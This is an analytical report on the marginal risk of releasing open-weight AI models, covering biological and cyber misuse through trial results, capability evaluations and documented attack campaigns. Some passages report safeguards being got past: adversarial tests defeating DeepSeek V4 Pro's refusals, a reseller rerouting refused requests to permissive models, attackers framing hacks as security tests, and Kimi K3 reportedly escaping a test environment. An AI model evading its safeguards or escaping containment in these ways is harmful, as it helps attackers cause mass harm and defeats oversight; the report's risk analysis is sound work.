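A rule that allowed any release adding less than 10% would approve all twenty. Smaller steps don't prevent this, since 49 releases that each add 1% also raise the risk by 63%. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* objects to the whole concept partly because a developer can make any increase look acceptable by reaching it gradually, and because ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10% a month.

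The post's author later conceded that simple addition overstates the total when the risks from different developers overlap. If two open models would help the same criminal equally well, the second adds no risk. Better defences can also cancel an increase. So ten releases won't necessarily raise the risk by 63%, but a developer who compares each model only with the last one would miss such a rise.

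Percentages can also hide the size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. If each of ten successive releases raises the expected toll by 5%, starting from 1,000 deaths a year, the first adds 50 deaths a year and the tenth adds 78.

One remedy is to set a tolerable level of total risk before comparing models, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects basing an open release on a comparison with the developer's previous one. However, a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model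 Forum, an industry body. The Forum also warns that a baseline that moves with the market may lead to "risk creep".

Assessing a release requires two comparisons. Comparing today's risk with the risk at a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, shows whether the total is tolerable. The release must also be compared with what people can already get, to show how much the developer would reduce risk by withholding it. If the total risk is intolerable but the release adds almost nothing to it, stopping that one release will help little, and the remedy has to be better defences or a rule that binds every developer.

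Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the alternatives.

 

Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed the framework. Tse and colleagues recommend the strictest checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. They also tell developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. This review is essential because the closed frontier keeps rising. A model well below it today may be more capable than o3 was in 2025, and it helps an attacker just as much however far ahead the closed models are.

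### When a rival would soon publish an equal model

Developers can also argue that someone else will publish a similar model anyway. Suppose a release would cause 100,000 deaths a year, but a rival would publish an equal model three months later. The release then brings the harm forward by three months and causes 25,000 additional deaths.

The research benefit shrinks in the same proportion, because safety researchers would also have had the rival's model three months later. The table gives two hypothetical values for that benefit, measured in lives saved through lower risk from later AI.

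| Research benefit per year | Net effect over a full year | Net effect over three months |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 lives saved | 40,000 saved | 10,000 saved |
| 60,000 lives saved | 40,000 lost | 10,000 lost |

If a rival will soon release a similar open-weight model, a developer's decision about its own release matters less, but the rival doesn't change whether that release does more good than harm. Someone who thinks the harm outweighs the research benefits can't use the rival to justify the release. If they think the benefits are greater, they lose most of the reason to hurry, because researchers will soon have the rival's model.

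Effects that happen only once are an exception. Suppose the release also reveals a training method that the rival would not have revealed, and that this leads to 15,000 deaths by making development faster and less careful. With the larger research benefit, the release would still save 25,000 lives on balance if the head start were a full year, but it would cause a net loss of 5,000 if the head start were three months. A shorter head start therefore makes it more important to check what else a release reveals.

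A developer usually has to guess when the rival will publish. If three months and a year are equally likely, the average delay is seven and a half months and the expected toll is 62,500. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable safety evaluations. That supports the view that gpt-oss changed little, but OpenAI could not have been sure of it beforehand. A release may also prompt a rival to publish sooner, in which case the release causes part of the harm that its developer blames on the rival.

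The discount also leaves most of the deaths uncounted. If several companies publish equivalent models over a year and 100,000 people die as a result, the first company can say it caused 25,000 deaths, and each of the others can say it caused none because the first model was already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that taking competitors' expected systems into account could lead every company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The discount is reasonable for a company that can't influence its rivals, but a government that can bind all of them should count all 100,000 deaths.

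### Signs of a badly chosen baseline

Someone reading a developer's case for a release can look for several warning signs:

- **The developer compares its model only with models that have no safeguards either.** This hides whatever protection closed models provide. The developer should also estimate how often attackers get past the safeguards of closed models, and how soon those companies stop them.
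- **The baseline is always the latest model.** The developer should also give the change since a fixed date, or small increases will go unnoticed.
- **The developer tests its own model with refusals intact but strips its competitors' models.** The new model will then look safer than it is. OpenAI did the reverse with gpt-oss, which made its own model look worse.
- **Few attackers could use the alternative.** An open model that needs a room full of chips doesn't show that an amateur already has the same help, and neither does a rival's model that exists only as a rumour.
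- **The developer uses different baselines for harm and benefit.** It may say that criminals gain nothing because similar models are already available, and also that the release will transform safety research. Researchers can download those similar models too, so the developer has to name something that its model offers them and the others don't.

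## Estimating the harm from biological misuse

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year combines several guesses. The toll depends on how many people a year seriously try to cause mass death with a pathogen, how likely each attempt is to succeed without the model, how much the model multiplies that chance, and how many people die when an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the four gives the expected toll with the model, and subtracting the expected toll without it gives the deaths the model adds.

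Suppose two groups a year try to start a pandemic, each has a 0.1% chance of success unaided, and a successful attempt kills 30 million people, as COVID-19 did. The expected toll is 2 × 0.1% × 30 million, or 60,000 deaths a year. If an open model makes success 1.5 times as likely, it adds 30,000 deaths a year, bringing the toll to 90,000. These inputs are illustrative, and the table changes one of them at a time.

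| Change to the example | Deaths the model adds per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 30,000 |
| One attempt every five years | 3,000 |
| Unaided chance of 0.01% | 3,000 |
| Unaided chance of 1% | 300,000 |
| Model multiplies the chance by 1.1 | 6,000 |
| Model multiplies the chance by 3 | 120,000 |
| A successful attempt kills 30,000 people | 30 |
| Model also leads two more groups a year to try | 120,000 |

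The estimate depends most on the number of deaths per successful attempt, because an attack can kill anything from a handful of people to many millions. The chance that an unaided attempt succeeds has the next largest effect, since nobody has good grounds for preferring 0.1% to 0.01% or 1%. Researchers have measured only the multiplier, and their laboratory measurements cover only novices. Even a perfect measurement of the multiplier would leave the total uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more, so people who agree about the experiments can still disagree about the danger.

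A multiplier also leaves out people who would never have tried without the model, and an experiment with volunteers can't count them. Nor does it work when the unaided chance of success is practically zero, because any multiple of zero is still zero. For a group that could not succeed without help, one has to directly estimate the chance of success with the model.

### What past attacks can tell

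Alexander points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, which is evidence about several of the factors. He adds that the list leaves out would-be attackers whom police caught before they could release anything, so the true failure rate is higher. Most of the agents that terrorists have favoured also don't spread from person to person, which limits deaths even when an attack works.

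Two well-known cases fit this picture. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s but lacked the right experience, and its biological attacks killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States with an agent that does not spread from person to person, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. Aum can also serve as a warning, though, because it had the intent and the resources, and a model might supply the know-how it lacked.

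The reply to Alexander is that a median ignores the rare event that accounts for nearly all the expected deaths. If 999 attempts kill nobody and one kills 30 million people, the median is zero but the average is 30,000 deaths per attempt. The record can't rule out such an average. If 30 groups had each tried once to start a pandemic and failed, the true chance of success per attempt could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a chance of 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures, far more than there have been.

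History is therefore fairly good evidence that few people attempt biological attacks, which supports a low number for the first factor in the calculation. It is poor evidence about how likely a serious attempt is to succeed. Calling the whole risk negligible would require a reason to think that the groups that do try could not cause a pandemic even with a model's help, and the laboratory evidence is more useful for judging that.

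### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on the multiplier comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All of them could use the internet. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to work without AI and 77 to work with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

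Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Staff gave the participants goals and safety training but no instructions, and the participants had to choose which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

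Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result provides no evidence that the models helped anyone complete the sequence.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance in the full sample but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

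Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

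The low completion rates are the trial's main weakness. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence, and outside experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. In fact nine people finished, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so its results are far too weak to prove that models don't help novices.

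The trial's results produce a wide range of estimates when put into the example above. A multiplier of 1.42 adds about 25,000 deaths a year, one of 2.62 adds about 97,000, and one of 0.74 would prevent about 16,000. The upper estimate is close to Greenblatt's total only because the example assumes two attempts a year and an unaided chance of 0.1%, neither of which the trial measured.

The trial provided no evidence that the benefit of using a model compounds over the many steps of an attack. If a model made each of three tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, the whole sequence would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, perhaps because people who manage one task tend to manage the next one anyway. But the participants did the tasks separately and never had to join them into one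 project, so compounding could still matter over a longer chain.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, while an attacker would have to find the equipment and materials without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the work, particularly DNA assembly. But a determined attacker could take a year instead of eight weeks, work with others, and practise with the model every evening, which the trial forbade. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

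### Why high test scores did not turn into laboratory success

Only four members of the AI group in Hong's trial finished, even though the group could use OpenAI's o3, which had outscored most expert virologists on a test of practical virology. That test, the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has 322 questions, many about troubleshooting experiments. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions those experts had answered.

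Scores have since risen further. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which reached 52.0% and outscored every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore them all.

Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant facts, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it correctly and recognise a bad answer. The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch. For the DNA task, the models often produced wrong sequences and named the wrong materials, so although the AI group sent in its first requests sooner than the internet group, it asked for the right things no more often.

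Some laboratory skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Poor use of the models may explain part of the result, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But participants who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells. This is some evidence against the idea that the novices would have done well just by asking more, though it doesn't show what they could have done with better training in how to ask.

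Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 tested more than knowledge but involved no laboratory work. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using a version of the model without safeguards. According to the model's system card, the plans written with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections against CBRN misuse, which it called a precaution. A better plan would help an attacker, but a novice would still have to do the bench work at which Hong's participants failed. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly says that company tests in general arguably miss the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the danger, so only experiments with people in laboratories are likely to settle the matter.

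These obstacles protect less against people who already have laboratory skills. SecureBio's virologists questioned the GPT-5.5 versions for about 22 hours and found that the models usually withheld practical details but still discussed concepts and research directions. They thought this probably limits how much the models help novices, but that experienced users could still benefit because they can fill in the details themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents, which carry out multi-step computer work on their own, can now run some biological design tasks, and that experts can use them to try far more designs than before.

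This matters for the calculation because skilled people start with a better chance of success. Doubling a 1% chance for one expert team adds as much risk as doubling a 0.1% chance for each of ten amateur groups. Hong's trial is therefore evidence about the group for whom current models probably matter least.

### What open models can do

Hong's participants used closed models, but their results may also apply to an open one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That makes it roughly equal to the leading models of August 2025, the last month of Hong's trial, when the AI group gained access to GPT-5. If DeepSeek's model is as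 good at biology as its overall score implies, a novice using it in spring 2026 would have got about as much help as Hong's participants did.

DeepSeek's own safeguards would have changed this very little. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly. But its safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of adversarial tests, including those on biology, and the model kept nearly all of its ability.

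CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, likewise got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous material, including on biological weapons, in a week-long project. Neither test shows whether the answers would get a novice further than Hong's participants got, because a model can write confidently about a weapon and be wrong, and the transcript would look just as frightening.

Official testing of newer open models has concentrated on hacking. The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model before its weights were released, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. Biological capability has to be estimated from how far open models lag behind closed ones. GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist in April 2026. If the lag is four months, open models would have reached that level in about August; if it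 is nine months, they would reach it in about January 2027. They may take longer if their developers have filtered biological material out of the training data or focused mostly on coding.

A physical trial takes longer than four months. Hong's began in June 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. If a similar trial had found that closed models could help novices complete the whole sequence, open models with the same general ability would probably have been available for download before the results were published. A developer that wants such results before releasing a model's weights would have to start with a closed version and wait, losing part of its lead over competitors each month.

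Another open model at DeepSeek V4's level in biology would add little harm. The larger harm would come from the first release that reliably helps a novice, or an experienced but isolated biologist, past a stage where earlier open models fail. Knowledge test scores don't show when a model can do this, since o3 had already outscored most experts without producing this effect in the laboratory.

### Whether defence can keep up

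In July 2026 more than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open models, partly on the grounds that they strengthen defence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed about biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour attackers in biology.

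The claim about defence holds up fairly well. Scientists designed one of the COVID-19 vaccines within days of getting the virus's genome, but regulators authorised the first vaccines only in December 2020, about eleven months later. Vaccinating most of the world's population took well over another year. Trials, manufacturing and delivery took nearly all of that time. AI can speed up design, which was already quick, but so far it does much less to speed up the other steps. "Years" is a little too strong for the first doses but about right for protecting most people.

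The claim about attack is much less certain. Amodei's concern is about sufficiently capable models, and the evidence from 2025 doesn't show that models were capable enough. Nearly 95% of Hong's AI group could not complete three simplified tasks in eight weeks, even in a laboratory already equipped for them. Physical work slows attackers too. But attackers don't need clinical trials, and they don't need factories because a contagious virus copies itself. If models ever remove most of the laboratory difficulty, an attacker's work could shrink to weeks while a defender's would still take a year or more.

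The asymmetry is weaker in two situations. The first is when the agent does not spread, because the harm stays local and doctors can treat the people exposed without vaccinating a whole population. The second is when governments can prepare defences before an attack. Stocks of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and systems that detect outbreaks early work against many pathogens, including natural ones. Screening DNA orders can also stop an attempt before the pathogen is made.

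Such preparation takes much longer than the lag between closed and open models. Alexander, writing about AI takeover, counts on closed models being about six months ahead, so that people can discover a danger in them and use them to prepare before an open model poses it. In biology, a warning of four or six months is enough to tighten some rules and perhaps start designing a vaccine, but not to build factories or refit buildings. A government that wants to be ready for open models with dangerous biological skills therefore has to start preparing before any closed model has shown those skills.

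Like Clark, Amodei has a commercial interest in closed models, but he denies wanting to ban open models and says that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to determine whether they favour the attacker. Such tests could measure how much a model helps with an attack but not how quickly a country would make and distribute a vaccine, so they would settle only half of his claim.

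This means that defenders' use of the same model offsets little of the added biological harm in the first months of an outbreak, and that preparedness affects the deaths per successful attempt, the factor with the widest range. In the example, cutting a pandemic's toll from 30 million to 3 million deaths would lower the model's added deaths from 30,000 to 3,000 a year. Stopping nine out of ten attempts would achieve the same reduction, but preparedness would also help against natural pandemics.

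### What monitoring of Claude revealed

Almost everything above concerns people who volunteered for an experiment. The best public source on people who sought such help on their own is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not say that any of them meant harm. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries because they were working scientists and most of the research could equally serve medicine. This is fair to the researchers, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgements.

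In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The company traced the request to a service reselling Claude to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties, in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the authorities and other AI companies. The operator was back within days and changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

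In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had mostly provided clerical help. A third user, also a customer of a reseller, used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about how certain viruses evade the immune system, and the filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms. The filter mostly did not intervene in those either, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons.

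Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for misuse. We can't use this count to estimate the first factor of the calculation, because research with a possible military use is very different from an attempt to kill people, and the search did not cover amateurs. But the search shows that skilled scientists with laboratories and state backing will disguise who they are to use the best models. This supports the objection that Greenblatt's toll leaves out states.

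Monitoring let Anthropic link accounts to one another and learn which topics its filters missed, but it did not stop the reseller for long. The filters did limit the bird flu researcher to weak models, but that restriction is useful only while no better model is available without such filters. Once an open model surpasses Haiku 4.5 in biology, a researcher in the same position can download it and get more help than Claude gave.

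Anthropic concludes from the toxin cases that filters can't detect a user's intent, and that a company can safely offer the most advanced biological skills only through programmes that first check each user's identity and purpose. A developer can run such a programme only while it keeps the weights to itself.

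## Estimating the harm from cyber misuse

Criminals and spies break into computer systems every day, so analysts can estimate cyber harm by starting from past attacks and asking how many more a release would cause. Biological attacks are so rare that most inputs to an estimate of their harm are guesses. Most of the damage from cyberattacks is lost money or stolen information. Defenders can sometimes repair a software flaw within days of learning about it, whereas a vaccine takes about a year. They can also look for flaws with the same model that an attacker would use, so an estimate has to subtract the harm that a release helps them prevent.

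In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk of cyber misuse. But in 2026 an open model completed an entire simulated attack on a weakly defended network, and a China-linked espionage group used another open model in attacks on more than 200 organisations.

### The lag in hacking ability

The best measurement of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI tested two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about as well.

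The first test consisted of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight call for ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

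The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released.

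AISI concludes that recent open models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which trailed by more than 7 months on the simulated network. AISI tested only two models, so one good release could account for much of the apparent narrowing. Still, the result is close to Epoch AI's 4-month estimate for general ability.

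The open models were also much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One long run on the simulated network |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

Someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. On short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI gave every model the same amount of text to process, so the lag it measured doesn't reflect this difference in price. An attacker with a fixed budget and many possible targets may do better with a cheap model that usually fails than with an expensive one that usually succeeds. The advantage disappears if the cheap model can't do a necessary step, or if its failures alert the target.

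AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one because nobody was defending it and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long project going.

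In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The most important limit of AISI's measurement is that, as AISI warned, it can't predict how soon open models will repeat those jumps.

### Kimi K3 and the April jump

UK AISI and CAISI got an early indication by testing Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on the same simulated network and on ExploitBench. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser to measure how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

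| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited at the most serious level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it access. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the gap between step 17 and step 28.5 is wider than it looks.

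For most attackers, though, the gap is smaller than it appears in the table. The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone who can run Kimi K3 can therefore use its full ability, whereas customers of a closed model must get past its safeguards to use the ability measured in the test.

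Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, but three months after the April jump it was still far below the leaders. A sudden advance in closed models can lengthen the lag even while open models keep improving. The Decoder suggests that the model's training may also explain the gap. An American official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such training would pass on little hacking skill. If the accusation is true, the filters on closed models also slow the spread of hacking ability to open ones. But the test scores are weak evidence for the accusation, because a model trained mostly on tasks other than hacking would show the same pattern.

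These results were preliminary, and the institutes' estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson later wrote that Kimi K3 had also broken out of an AISI test environment, although it did not try to break into other companies' websites. The only published scores for its successor, K3.1 Pro, on finding and exploiting flaws are Moonshot's own.

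### What defenders have to do during the lag

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. That time helps only if defenders get access to the closed model and use it to search important software for vulnerabilities, the software's makers then write fixes, and the organisations that run the software install them.

The last step is usually the slowest. Suppose a closed model reveals a set of flaws, and each month organisations repair a fixed share of the remaining vulnerable systems. The table shows how many systems would still be vulnerable when an open model caught up.

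| Share repaired each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 87% | 82% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 35% |
| 25% | 32% | 13% | 6% |

If organisations repair 2% of the systems still vulnerable each month, even a ten-month lag leaves most of them open to attack. At 25% a month, four months is enough to protect about two-thirds. Faster repair can therefore protect more systems than a longer lag, and delaying a release by three months helps far more where organisations install fixes promptly. Browsers and phones mostly update automatically, but a hospital may not be able to update an old machine at all.

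Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Everyone else depends on those organisations to find software flaws and on software makers to distribute the fixes.

Finding more flaws can also hurt organisations that install fixes slowly, since attackers can learn of a flaw when its fix is published. China-linked groups now exploit some newly disclosed flaws in less than a day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in the magazine that the best models are probably increasing the number of disclosed flaws, while defenders have less and less time to respond to each one.

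Many successful attacks don't use new flaws. In one of the intrusions that CrowdStrike investigated in October 2026, a Greek government body had probably not changed its access keys since 2022, despite having four years to do so. *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's advice, which is mostly basic maintenance: changing keys after any suspected leak, updating internet-facing equipment, and monitoring every machine, including servers that outsiders supposedly can't reach. An organisation can do all of this without access to a frontier model.

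### Attacks with DeepSeek's models

The intrusion in Greece was part of the best-documented large campaign to use a model from an open-weight developer. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, the company's name for an espionage group linked to China. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, beginning on 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence companies.

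The group used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important points.

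CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, which is a safe minimum. The company's broader estimate is about 140 compromised targets, including some where it had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports this estimate second-hand, from what the company told another outlet, CyberScoop.

AI mostly made the attackers faster, and their techniques were familiar. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, said that a person typing commands usually manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Meyers says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* that organisations can still detect and stop such attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock. The advice is sound, although CrowdStrike sells that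 kind of monitoring.

Other groups use the same program. The FBI said in a notice on 13 November that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes two of the cases in the notice. In one, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, a single break-in affecting a cloud backup service opened the way to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

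In December, LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that US officials increasingly suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX against government systems, including an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database. The agencies had not officially confirmed the link to China, and the report doesn't name the model used, so the attacks can't yet be counted as harm from open weights.

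### Whether the attackers needed open weights

Even the DeepSeek campaign doesn't prove that publishing weights caused the harm. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service, and CrowdStrike has not established whether the group used that service or downloaded the weights. Korea JoongAng Daily reports only that the group may have cut its costs by running models on its own machines. If the group used DeepSeek's service, the company could have monitored the requests and closed the accounts, and withholding the weights would have made no difference. But DeepSeek could achieve little now by policing its service more strictly, because the group could switch to a downloaded copy.

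*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026), by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, observes that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. It cites reports by Anthropic and OpenAI about people who misused their services. Nobody can monitor open models the way these companies monitor their services, so the published record almost certainly overstates closed models' share of criminal use.

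The FBI's evidence is newer and comes partly from computers that attackers controlled. The bureau found that Chinese models were the most common on those running ARTEX, and that DeepSeek's small Flash models dominated. It attributed this to the models' ability, low price and lack of noticeable safeguards when users presented an attack as a legitimate security test. This is better evidence of which models attackers choose for themselves, but it covers only one program, whose users may be unusually likely to choose Chinese models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded ARTEX activity on decoy systems and judged with moderate confidence that it came from various China-linked groups.

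Price seems to matter as much as ability. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said in August that it had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, which it thought too expensive for hackers to run. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* quotes the firm's chief analyst as saying that hackers want Western models but need much more effort to get past their safeguards. The strongest open model therefore may not add the most to present harm. A cheap model that matched Mythos Preview would probably add far more than another expensive one at Kimi K3's level.

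In a single intrusion during the October campaign, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. At the prices in AISI's test, a rough estimate of the cost is $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus. If each of 200 targets required as much, the totals would be about $3,300 and $238,000. A government could easily afford the higher total, but a small criminal gang might not be able to. Price matters less to attackers with stolen access, and Amazon found some using stolen keys to run the models that helped them steal more keys.

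Researchers disagree about how much safeguards protect against misuse. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, based on traces left by attackers, found that most of the attackers could persuade models to comply without sophisticated methods. Rescorla (2026), a security expert, argues that developers can't practically prevent misuse by skilled users. If they are right, a new open model helps skilled attackers less, because they can already use closed ones. TeamT5's account suggests that safeguards still slow attackers down, which matters when they want to attack hundreds of targets at once.

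The benefit to beginners is also uncertain. The FBI warns that ARTEX enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, but Talos found that novices had limited success and that skilled users gained much more. Experts disagree about how skilled Vapor Panda is. Meyers considers it a sophisticated group that can now attack more targets. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Rohit Nambiar, a Google researcher, called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers. Nambiar also saw no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement. An estimate of cyber harm should therefore include additional attacks by capable groups before it assumes many capable beginners.

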